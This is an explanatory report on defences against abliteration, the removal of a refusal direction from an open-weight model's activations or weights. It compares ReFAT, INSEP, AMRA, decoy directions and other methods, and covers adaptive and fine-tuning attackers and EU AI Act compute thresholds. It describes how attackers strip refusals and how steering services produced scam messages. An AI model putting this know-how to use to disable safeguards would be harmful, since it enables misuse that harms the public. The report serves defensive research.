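The right defence depends on who can change the model. A provider that hosts a model can keep control of its activations and add safeguards outside it. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control at release, so the safeguards have to be built into the weights and withstand editing. Researchers have proposed several such safeguards, and in their own tests most make abliteration much less successful, but none of the tests rules out success by a more determined attacker.

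### Who can make the edit?

A representation-level attack changes a model's activations, or the weights that produce them, to disable its safeguards. An attacker would normally have to steal the weights or get into the provider's systems to do this to a hosted model. The provider's first defence is therefore ordinary computer security, such as restricting who may change the model and checking that the running weights match the approved version.

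A provider that lets customers steer its models gives up part of this control. Korznikov and colleagues obtained scam and blackmail messages from one such service using its default settings. Such a provider could limit customers to vectors and strengths it has tested, and check the model's answers separately.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, list four further controls that a provider can add to a hosted model: input filters, rate limits, monitoring and revocable access. Input filters check each request before the model answers. Rate limits restrict how many requests a user can send in a given period. In the earlier example, where each attempt has a 3% chance of success, limiting an attacker to five attempts instead of 50 would cut the chance of at least one success from 78% to 14%. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across many requests, and the provider can then close the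 account.

A filter that reads only text also protects against a developer's own mistakes. It adds computation to every request, and it can block or reroute harmless requests, as Claude Fable 5's classifier did.

None of these controls constrains someone who runs an open-weight model privately. Brugere and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, and unlimited computing time. Their defender acts once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, assume an attacker with limited resources who knows which defence the developer used and can adapt to it. Both groups leave out attackers who fine-tune the model, which is a large gap because fine-tuning can also remove refusals.

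Defences built into the weights also depend on the attacker having no undefended copy of the model. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, stresses that a developer must apply his method before first releasing the weights, because an attacker could otherwise alter the original model. These defences can therefore protect future models, but not the unprotected ones that people have already downloaded.

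### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

Abliteration works because a model relies heavily on one or a few directions in its activations to refuse. A developer can suppress those directions during training and teach the model to refuse without them. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this method called ReFAT.

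They first tested four kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and all four moved the models' activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This is good evidence that a jailbreak can make a model represent a harmful request as harmless, and it suggests that one defence could work against both jailbreaks and abliteration.

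ReFAT then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and about as many harmless requests paired with helpful answers. In some of the training passes on harmful requests, it removes the refusal component from the activations, so the model has to learn to recognise harm from other signals. The finished model runs without this removal.

The method is a cheap form of adversarial training, which solves this problem:

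maximise over θ the minimum over δ of S(h + δ; θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, h for the activations on a harmful request, and δ for a change of size at most ε to those activations. S measures how strongly the model prefers a refusal to a harmful answer. The minimum is the value of S under the most damaging change, and training adjusts the weights to make the model refuse despite that change.

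Latent adversarial training, an older method, searches during training for a damaging change to the model's activations. Yu and colleagues estimate that it takes 11 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. ReFAT always removes the refusal direction instead of searching for a change. It needs about 50% more forward passes, in which the model processes text, than ordinary fine-tuning, but no extra backward passes, which calculate how to change the weights.

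To justify this shortcut, Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions. The refusal direction was among the most damaging when they took it from the last few layers. However, 99 random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are unlikely to include one close to the worst possible. The attack success rates in the next table are better evidence. The researchers measured them on 400 harmful requests after removing the refusal direction.

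| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same examples without suppressing the direction, so the difference between the last two columns shows what the suppression added. ReFAT also cut the success rate of an adaptive jailbreak from 30–70% to 9–22%. General knowledge scores changed by less than one point. The share of XSTest's harmless questions that Mistral answered fell by 4 percentage points, but it fell just as much with ordinary refusal training.

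Some jailbreaks still worked, especially those that led the model to write in a language or style unlike its training examples. Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied examples to calculate the refusal direction.

They recalculate that direction every few training steps, because a model's activations change along with its weights. DeepRefusal, a related method described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), instead uses one direction calculated before training. The direction was meant to make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. Directions updated during training were unstable and often failed these tests. The paper reports that the fixed direction was sufficient to improve safety. However, the model may come to rely on a different direction that the training never suppressed.

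Latent adversarial training is not tied to any single direction, so it should in principle be more general. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey of earlier work, its inventors tested it against jailbreaks, hidden triggers and attempts to recover unlearned knowledge, but not against abliteration. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that one training run takes about 15 hours on a single data-centre graphics processor, compared with about eight for ReFAT. All three methods require access to the weights, and developers must repeat the training for each new version of a model.

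### Strengthening or spreading the refusal

A developer can also strengthen the refusal signal directly. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) do this in *Turning the Spell Around* by permanently editing a model's weights to push activations towards refusal. Their method needs only 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and no fine-tuning. They report that it raised the share of harmful requests refused by Yi-6B from 81.3% to 99.5%, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.6% to 97.7%. For the smallest model in the study, the share of harmless requests answered fell further, from 98.6% to 91.4%.

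The researchers tested their method on harmful requests and jailbreaks, but not against a later attempt to remove the refusal direction. A stronger signal along the same direction may be just as easy to remove. The method could be more useful for repair, since the researchers also report that it restored refusals in models that others had fine-tuned to ignore safety. A platform hosting such a model could apply the method without the original developer's help.

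In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) try to spread out the refusal signal in a model's activations. They suspect that short, formulaic refusals concentrate this signal, which makes the behaviour easy to isolate. They therefore train models to give extended refusals with three parts: a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation.

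The training data contained 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals written by GPT-4o and 5,711 harmless prompts with ordinary answers. The next table gives the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused.

| Model | Ordinary, before abliteration | Ordinary, after | Extended, before abliteration | Extended, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
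| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The researchers report that abliteration lowered refusal rates by at most 10% in models trained on extended refusals, against 70% to 80% in ordinary models. The training lowered general knowledge scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. However, abliteration did more damage to the defended models than to the ordinary ones. The defended Llama model's knowledge score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and only 89.1% of its answers remained coherent.

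That damage may deter an attacker who wants a useful model. It also makes the refusal figures slightly less certain, because an automated judge may count a garbled answer as a refusal. The researchers did not measure false refusals. Kim and Kim found that models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless requests, which is encouraging, but their finding may not apply to extended refusals, which keep the explicit refusal that Kim and Kim left out.

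The defence requires the model's weights, 10,000 examples and one fine-tuning run. It also has a drawback in use, because each refusal is longer and opens with information about the topic. An evaluator should check that this information contains nothing harmful.

### Redirecting harmful internal states

In representation rerouting, the developer fine-tunes the model to redirect activations that would normally lead to a harmful answer. This targets those activations rather than the decision to refuse, so the model may fail to produce harmful content even if an attacker suppresses the refusal. It may also produce nonsense instead of a clear refusal, so tests of this defence need to measure coherence as well as harm.

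Zou and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 under the name circuit breakers. The survey by Brugere and colleagues lists eight attacks in the original tests, most of them jailbreaks and none of them abliteration. The original results therefore provide little evidence of how well rerouting resists permanent removal of the refusal direction. According to Muhamed and colleagues, each training run takes about one hour on a single data-centre graphics processor. Like the other trained defences, rerouting requires access to the weights and suitable examples.

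### Hiding or disguising the refusal signal

An attacker must find the refusal direction before removing it. Truong's method, AMRA, aims to make the direction harder to find, and it requires no fine-tuning. It edits the parts of the model that write the refusal signal into the activations so that they write faint random patterns instead. It then edits the parts that read the activations so that they respond to these patterns roughly as they did to the original signal.

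Truong tested AMRA on two models, using a refusal score that is higher when a model has a stronger tendency to refuse. Abliteration lowered Llama 3 8B's score from 10.0 to 5.7 without the defence and from 10.2 to 7.8 with it. It lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The defence prevented much of the loss, but Truong acknowledges that the attack still partly succeeded on Gemma.

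The loss of ability also differed between the models. Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.2% to 68.8%, while Gemma's fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong attributes the larger loss to the stronger edit that his search selected for Gemma. A developer would have to find settings for each model and check its abilities afterwards, although the edit is permanent and adds no computation when the model runs.

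Decoy Direction Optimization leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a stronger, misleading one. It changes a few neurons that contribute little to the model so that they respond to the refusal signal by producing a large decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction. When the refusal signal is strong, the decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so harmful requests activate it much more than harmless ones do.

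Suppose harmful and harmless requests originally differ by 3 units along the refusal direction. If the decoy adds a difference of 12 units at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the overall difference and the refusal direction is:

3 / √(3² + 12²) ≈ 0.24

Without the decoy, the overlap would be 1. An attacker who assumes that the largest difference is the refusal signal will mostly find the decoy. Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general limit on the overlap. Low overlap does not prove that refusal survives, because even a small component may affect refusal. The defence therefore also needs tests of behaviour.

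In Muhamed and colleagues' tests on Llama 3 8B, the decoy reduced the average success rate of standard abliteration from 85.1% to 1.8%. It kept the rate below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. Each run takes about two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor and leaves the rest of the model's weights unchanged. They say this takes 30 to 450 times less compute than the trained defences, but they tried 30 configurations per model, so finding a good one would take about an hour.

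An attacker who repeatedly adapted to the defended model still reached a success rate of 65%. One adaptive jailbreak that rephrases requests succeeded more than a third of the time, and the researchers recommend input filters against such attacks.

The decoy slightly increased over-refusal, so Muhamed and colleagues added a second edit to correct it. The model then answered 99.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 91.6% with the decoy alone and 94.8% for the original model. Compliance with direct harmful requests stayed at 0.4%, and none of the four jailbreaks they tested became more successful. The success rate of an automated attack on the weights rose slightly, from 18.0% to 22.3%.

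This is a promising counterexample to the pattern in which edits that reduce unnecessary refusals also weaken necessary ones. But it comes from one model that refused few harmless questions to begin with, and the edit corrected a side effect of another edit. It would be more convincing if the correction also worked on a model that refuses many harmless questions.

### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

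INSEP tries to remove the difference that an attacker looks for, while keeping the model's behaviour the same. It measures the difference along the refusal direction with a separability ratio:

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the direction. The variances v₁ and v₂ measure how widely each group spreads around its average.

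Suppose three harmful requests have positions 4, 5 and 6, and three harmless ones have positions 0, 1 and 2. The averages are 5 and 1, and each variance is 2/3, so d is 4² / (2/3 + 2/3), or 12. After training, the harmful requests might have positions 1, 3 and 5 and the harmless ones 0, 2 and 4. The averages are now 3 and 2, and each variance is 8/3, so d falls to 1² / (8/3 + 8/3), or about 0.19. The groups now overlap, so their averages are of little help in locating the refusal signal.

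To change d, the model has to change how the groups overlap. Shrinking all the activations would leave d the same, because making every position ten times smaller would make both the top and bottom of the ratio 100 times smaller.

It would be easy to make the groups overlap by destroying the model's ability to refuse. INSEP therefore minimises a combined loss:

L = λ₁(d / d₀) + λ₂R + λ₃C + λ₄P

The first term is the separability ratio relative to d₀, its value before training. R penalises departures from the original model's refusals, and C penalises departures from its answers to harmless requests. P trains the model to refuse a harmful request even when its answer already begins with words of agreement. The four λ values weight the four terms.

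At each step, the method selects the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to separate and adjusts the model to make them overlap. The developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional weights for 150 steps. This requires access to the model before release and a varied collection of prompts. The researchers also extended the default 1,627 harmful prompts to 5,056 by adding paraphrases and translations.

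Brugere and colleagues checked the mechanism on Llama 3.2 1B. Before training, a randomly chosen harmful request was further along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. Another direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the model had not lost the information needed to tell them apart. Removing that direction also failed to disable refusal. The average harm score was 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.395 when the researchers did the same to the undefended model.

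This explains the apparent conflict between INSEP and extended refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests remained far apart after abliteration in their defended models, and they took this as a sign of strength. INSEP brings the two groups together along one direction but leaves them apart along others, and the model can still use those differences.

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion weights. They report an average harm score of 0.083 with INSEP and 0.499 without a defence. With INSEP, Phi-4 refused about 22% of harmless test prompts, whereas no undefended model refused more than about 10%.

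The term that preserves harmless answers was essential. Without it, harm scores on Qwen 2.5 7B fell further under all five attacks, but only 59% of the answers were coherent.

Brugere and colleagues do not claim that INSEP stops every attacker. They did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, and the attacks in their main tests used prompts much like those in the defence's training data. The defence still worked in one smaller test with entirely different prompts.

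AMRA, decoys and INSEP may also hinder people with good reasons to edit a model. A hospital that wanted to steer an open-weight model away from unnecessary refusals might obtain a vector that mostly captures a decoy or random variation. Developers could reduce this problem by correcting over-refusal before they release a defended model.

### Resisting fine-tuning

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful answers does not need to find a refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues applied a short attack of this kind to Llama 3.2 1B. The harm score was 0.717 with the INSEP defence and 0.727 without it, so INSEP made almost no difference.

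Tamper-resistant training addresses this threat by simulating harmful changes to the weights during training and adjusting the model so that its safeguards survive them. This goes further than ReFAT, which suppresses a signal while the model processes a request but does not simulate an attacker's retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (2025) designed the best-known version, TAR, for open-weight models.

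Simulating attacks during training takes more compute, and only someone who controls the weights before release can do it. The protection also depends on how closely the simulated attacks match real ones. A model that withstands short fine-tuning runs may still fail after longer runs or runs on different data, so evaluators should include attacks that the developer did not simulate.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

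A developer can also leave dangerous material out of a model's pretraining text. This protection does not depend on refusal. If a model never learned how to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, removing its refusals will not reveal the steps.

Removing knowledge after training is less secure than filtering it out of the training text, because much of it can remain in the weights. Tampering recovered such knowledge in Che and colleagues' experiments. Filtering should leave less to recover, although a model may still work out some missing facts from related material.

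Filtering training data is expensive for an existing model because the developer would have to train it again from the beginning. For a new model, the developer has to search an enormous body of text and decide what to exclude. Users of an open-weight model cannot choose what was excluded from its training data.

Filtering works best when the danger comes from specialised knowledge that few legitimate users need. It is much less suitable for computer security, because finding a flaw to repair it requires many of the same skills as finding one to exploit. Removing all the relevant material would make the model worse at defence and ordinary programming. Filtering offers little protection against harmful text that requires no special knowledge, such as threats or scam messages.

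An attacker can also supply knowledge that the model lacks. Fine-tuning on dangerous documents could teach the model their contents, and a model with web search could read them when needed. The attacker would still have to find reliable material, which is hard for a novice but less so for an expert. A provider that hosts the model can filter the documents the model retrieves, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot control which documents its users supply.

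## How well do these defences hold up?

Several of these defences have done worse in other researchers' tests than in their inventors' tests, and none has withstood every kind of attack. INSEP performed best in the largest comparison so far, but its inventors ran that comparison and designed its scoring. Nobody else appears to have replicated the results.

### A comparison of seven defences

Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier evaluations and found that no abliteration defence had been tested against more than one abliteration attack, compared with more than four rival defences, or tested on more than five models. They therefore tested INSEP and six other defences against the same five attacks on the same eight models.

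The seven defences are INSEP, ReFAT, AMRA, latent adversarial training, representation rerouting, ART and Booster. ART, from Kuo, Yadav and Smith's *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), trains a model to avoid harmful answers even after simulated abliteration. Booster is designed to protect against harmful fine-tuning, and Brugere and colleagues included it in case that protection also helped against abliteration.

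Four of the attacks edit a model's weights to remove refusal, and the fifth starts the model's answer with words of agreement. The researchers prepared each defence three times on each model. They ran three of the attacks three times on each defended copy and the other two once, which gave 33 harm measurements for each combination of defence and model. A classifier scored harm from 0 to 1 on requests that were not in any defence's training data.

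To avoid rewarding a defence that breaks the model, the researchers combined harm with the quality of the answers in a composite score:

C = (1 − H) × Q × K

H is the average harm across the five attacks. Q is the lowest of three shares: answers that are coherent, answers that address the question, and harmless prompts that the model does not refuse. K is the share of the original model's general-knowledge score that remains, capped at 1.

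On Qwen 2.5 7B, the calculations for INSEP and AMRA are:

INSEP: (1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865

AMRA: (1 − 0.0632) × 0.527 × 0.848 ≈ 0.419

The published scores are 0.864 and 0.416 because they are averages of the composite scores from three runs. The next table gives results for all seven defences on this model.

| Defence | Average harm | Harm under the worst attack | Lowest quality share (Q) | Composite |
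| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.607 |
| Booster | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.551 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.517 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.471 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.291 |

On Qwen, AMRA had the lowest average harm, but its composite score was 0.055 below the undefended model's because only about half of its answers were coherent and addressed the question. That gap is much smaller than the score's standard error of 0.197, so the test doesn't establish that AMRA is worse than no defence. The large standard error also shows that AMRA's results vary a lot from run to run, which is a problem for a developer who will release only one version.

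Across the eight models, every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model at least once. ART and latent adversarial training did so on two models, and ReFAT did so on five.

### Average harm and worst-case harm

Average harm measures how well a defence covers a range of attacks. It suits a developer who expects different people to try different methods. Worst-case harm measures the harm when an attacker tries all five attacks and keeps the most successful result. It is more relevant for an open-weight model, because one person can find the best attack and share the altered model with everyone else.

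The ranking of the defences depends on how harm is measured. The next table gives each defence's mean composite across the eight models, first with average harm and then with worst-case harm. AMRA's figures cover seven models because it did not work with Phi-4's structure.

| Defence | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst-case harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.563 | 0.323 |
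| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 |

Whether a defence looks worse than none depends partly on how the evaluator combines the attacks. ReFAT and AMRA look worse than no defence when harm is averaged across attacks, but every defence beats having none when the measure is worst-case harm. AMRA's worst-case score is almost twice that of the undefended models (higher is better). On Qwen 2.5 7B, its worst-case composite is 0.395, compared with 0.145 for the undefended model.

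Average harm can also hide an attack that defeats the defence. After the researchers tuned representation rerouting on Qwen 2.5 7B, four of the five attacks produced harm scores of 0.03 or less, but the fifth produced 0.82. The composite score was 0.763 using average harm, but would be only about 0.16 using worst-case harm.

INSEP was more consistent, but it was much weaker on Mistral 7B than on the other models. Average harm there was 0.29 with INSEP and 0.73 without a defence. Representation rerouting had a slightly higher worst-case composite on Mistral 7B (0.581 against INSEP's 0.559), but only 62% of the model's answers were coherent under that defence.

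### How much does AMRA damage a model?

Truong, who invented AMRA, reported much smaller quality losses. On Llama 3 8B, the general-knowledge score fell from 69.1% to 68.8%, and the error in predicting ordinary text rose by about 2%. On Gemma 2 9B, the knowledge score fell from 74.1% to 69.3%, and the prediction error rose by 18%. He did not measure whether the models' answers were coherent or addressed the question.

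The two papers tested different models, so these results conflict less with the benchmark than they seem to. In the benchmark, AMRA left at least 98% of answers coherent on Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. It did the most damage to Gemma 2 2B, where 19% of answers were coherent and the knowledge score fell from 58.2% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Both papers therefore found more damage on a Gemma model than on a Llama model. But AMRA protected less on the two models where it preserved coherence, with average harm of 0.39 on Llama and 0.54 on Mistral.

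A defence's score also depends on its settings. Truong searched for good settings for each model, while the main benchmark used defaults. When Brugere and colleagues tried 100 configurations of AMRA on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best composite score was 0.743. That figure comes from one run chosen from many, so it probably overstates what a developer could expect. Still, AMRA's settings on that model partly explain its poor score in the main table.

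### Different results for the same defence

Three groups have tested ReFAT against removal of the refusal direction on a version of Mistral 7B. Two measured attack success, and the third measured average harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Who ran the test | Without ReFAT | With ReFAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues, who invented it | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 86.3% | 57.6% |
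| Brugere and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.59 |

ReFAT reduced the problem by about three quarters in its inventors' test, by a third in the next test and by less than a fifth in the last. The tests used different requests and judges, so the figures are not directly comparable, but those differences may not fully explain such a large gap. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from its published description because no public code existed, and small differences in training could have weakened their version.

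The results for latent adversarial training on Mistral differ even more. Muhamed and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 4.2%, while Brugere and colleagues measured average harm of 0.71 under a similar attack. The version that resisted the attack answered only 63.6% of XSTest's harmless questions, whereas the other answered about 94% of the harmless prompts in its own test. The first version may have learned to refuse much more, in which case the two groups tested very different models under the same name.

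The two groups partly agree on representation rerouting. Muhamed and colleagues found that it cut attack success from 85.1% to 1.1% on Llama 3 8B, but only from 90.7% to 77.6% on Qwen3 8B. Brugere and colleagues found that, at its default settings, it had almost no benefit on two other Qwen models. A defence that works on one model family may therefore not work on another.

The disagreements fit the broader argument in *TamperBench* that evaluations of tamper resistance are hard to reproduce because researchers use different attacks, metrics and assumptions about the attacker. In the paper's tests, current defences applied during safety training largely failed.

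### Was the comparison fair to INSEP's rivals?

Brugere and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase invented INSEP, the winning method, chose the attacks and designed the composite. They also made several other choices that may have favoured INSEP.

INSEP's training specifically prepares for one of the five attacks, which supplies words of agreement. ART includes similar training, but most of the other defences do not. The attackers' prompts also resembled INSEP's training data.

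ART may have been at a particular disadvantage. Its published learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, was meant for training the whole model. Brugere and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and they acknowledge that the published rate is too low for this. They raised it on two models but kept it on the other six, including the two on which ART scored below the undefended model. In addition, Kuo and colleagues designed ART to be combined with other defences, but the benchmark tested it alone.

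Two other checks support INSEP's lead. With the attack that supplies words of agreement left out, INSEP still had the highest mean composite score (0.789, against 0.540 for ART) and came first on seven of the eight models. When the researchers tried 100 configurations of each of five methods on Qwen 2.5 7B, the best rival reached 0.763, below the 0.864 that INSEP scored with its default settings. INSEP's lead over the other defences in this test is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

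The comparison also leaves out two recent defences, including Decoy Direction Optimization, which appeared after Brugere and colleagues had run their tests. Muhamed and colleagues report that it reduced the success of standard abliteration on Mistral 7B to zero, so a direct comparison on the model where INSEP performed worst would be especially useful.

The other omission is *Bait-and-Recover* (2026), which corrupts the signal that an attacker measures and restores it in the next layer. It was tested on four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models against an automated search for the most damaging edit, limited to edits that changed the model's other behaviour very little. With the defence, the lowest refusal rate that the search could reach rose from an average of 16.25% to 71.75%. This is a large improvement, but the best attack still prevented more than a quarter of refusals. *Bait-and-Recover* acknowledges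 that some ways of estimating the refusal direction remain a weakness.

### Attackers who adapt

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on Llama 3.2 1B against an attacker who searched more widely for the refusal signal, but not against one who optimised a new direction against the defended model. Worst-case harm with INSEP rose from 0.15 in the main tests to 0.33 under the wider search, still well below the undefended model's 0.80. Extending INSEP to cover this search lowered worst-case harm to 0.13, but training took 500 steps instead of 150.

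Muhamed and colleagues went further and let an attacker measure the defended model again after each edit, for up to eight rounds. On Llama 3 8B, the highest attack success rates were:

| Defence | Standard abliteration | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RepBend, which reshapes activations during training | 4.8% | 58% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 60% |
| Decoy Direction Optimization | 1.8% | 65% |
| Representation rerouting | 1.1% | 75% |

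All four defences stopped at least 95% of standard abliteration attempts but failed more than half the time against an attacker who kept adapting. The defence that did best against standard abliteration did worst against the adaptive attack. This pattern is clear even though the figures for standard abliteration are averages over four versions of the attack and the decoy figures come from two slightly different configurations. INSEP has not been tested against an adaptive attacker, so its high benchmark score is weak evidence that it would do better.

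### Attackers who fine-tune

The short fine-tuning attack that defeated INSEP on Llama 3.2 1B also defeated the other six defences. Harm scores ranged from 0.705 to 0.790 with a defence, compared with 0.727 without one. Four of the seven defences had worse scores than the undefended model, including Booster, which was designed for this threat.

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the main benchmark, partly because it did not separate good defences from bad ones. That makes sense for ranking defences against abliteration, but a developer deciding whether to release a model most needs to know about an attack that works equally well against every defence.

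Kuo and colleagues tried combining defences on Llama 3.1 8B. Five methods designed to resist fine-tuning reduced its success, by up to 26% in the case of TAR, but remained vulnerable to abliteration. ART reduced the success of abliteration by 34% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Together, TAR and ART partly resisted both attacks, but fine-tuning still succeeded in 43% of cases and abliteration in 67%.

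*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly concludes that a measure that resists one kind of tampering can fail against another. It adds that nobody yet knows whether developers can make models resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse. The technical reports for most leading open-weight models do not include tampering tests.

### Does safety training from the start last longer?

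The defences above all modify a finished model. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, asked whether refusals last longer if a developer builds safety into the pretraining text. They used six versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, whose creators had varied this text:

- unfiltered text
- only text that a classifier rated safe
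- safe text plus unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary material
- the same mixture with tags marking harmful content
- the same mixture with examples of refusals instead of tags
- all of these measures together

The researchers added four ordinary open-weight models and tested all ten with and without abliteration, making 20 systems. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. ChatGPT-5 judged whether each answer was a refusal. Its judgements had already closely matched those of people on a sample of 200 answers.

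The version with all the measures kept the most refusals after abliteration. Adding either tags or refusal examples to the rewritten text also reduced the loss. Unfiltered text and filtering alone gave little protection. Before abliteration, the version with rewritten text but no tags or refusal examples refused more harmful prompts than any other, so a developer who compared only the unedited models would have chosen it. It lost many of those refusals after abliteration.

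Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining measures spreads safety signals more widely through the model, which makes them harder to remove. This is plausible, but they did not measure that spread. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is especially fragile, although none of the six versions used refusal examples without other measures.

The test also used only 50 harmful prompts, so a measured refusal rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the paper reports no error bars. The edit may also have been weak on some models. It did not reduce refusals in Qwen3 14B, whereas Brugere and colleagues measured average harm of 0.65 after a similar edit to the same model. Some of the apparent resistance in the SmolLM2 versions could therefore come from a weak attack.

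The study counted refusals and did not measure whether the model's answers would help someone cause harm, so the poor result for filtering alone does not show that filtering fails to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model.

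## Do current rules require a new evaluation after an edit?

In the European Union, whether an edit requires a new evaluation depends mainly on who makes it. The developer of one of the most advanced models may have to reassess its risks before releasing an edited version, even if the edit involved no training. Another organisation that edits the same model almost certainly has no such duty, because the EU's test for when it becomes responsible is based on how much computing power the edit uses, and an activation-level edit uses very little.

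### When a modifier becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act does not settle who is responsible after somebody else modifies the model, as the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to fill this gap.

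The guidelines measure training in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. They normally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses systemic risk, meaning harm that could spread widely across the EU. Only providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them for that risk and reduce it. Other providers mainly have to document their models, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

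Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

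### How far below the threshold is an edit?

The guidelines give an approximate formula for the training compute of a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for a modifier is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Suppose a developer builds a steering vector from 200 examples of 500 tokens each. Even if each of these 100,000 tokens took as much computation as a training token, the total would be about 4.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or one 50-millionth of the threshold.

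Constrained ablation takes far more computation, because its search ran for up to two hours on one data-centre graphics processor. For such cases, the guidelines multiply the number of processors by the running time in seconds, the peak speed and the share of that speed in use:

1 × 7,200 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The speed and the 50% share come from the guidelines' examples. The result is about 1/67,000 of the threshold, and the same processor would have to run for about 15 years to reach it.

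For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the compute that legally counts may be zero. Abliteration changes the weights, but it doesn't need a large training run either.

### Could a small edit still count?

Current rules could arguably require a new evaluation after such an edit. The one-third criterion is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether systemic risk has changed significantly. Removing the refusals of a model that can help with cyberattacks might change that risk a great deal while using almost no compute. The guidelines are not binding, they call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

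According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission wants developers to be able to build on existing models without a heavy regulatory burden. An organisation that steers a model today can therefore reasonably expect the Commission not to treat it as the provider.

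The guidelines justify their compute threshold by the additional data and capabilities that large modifications involve. Compute is a sensible proxy for new knowledge, because teaching a model many new things usually takes a lot of training, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model has lost safeguards. The guidelines name fine-tuning as one way to modify a model but do not discuss steering.

The threshold may change. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet it and says its approach may evolve. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed a review of compute thresholds among the year's priorities, though that review may not cover the threshold for modifiers.

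### What the original provider must do

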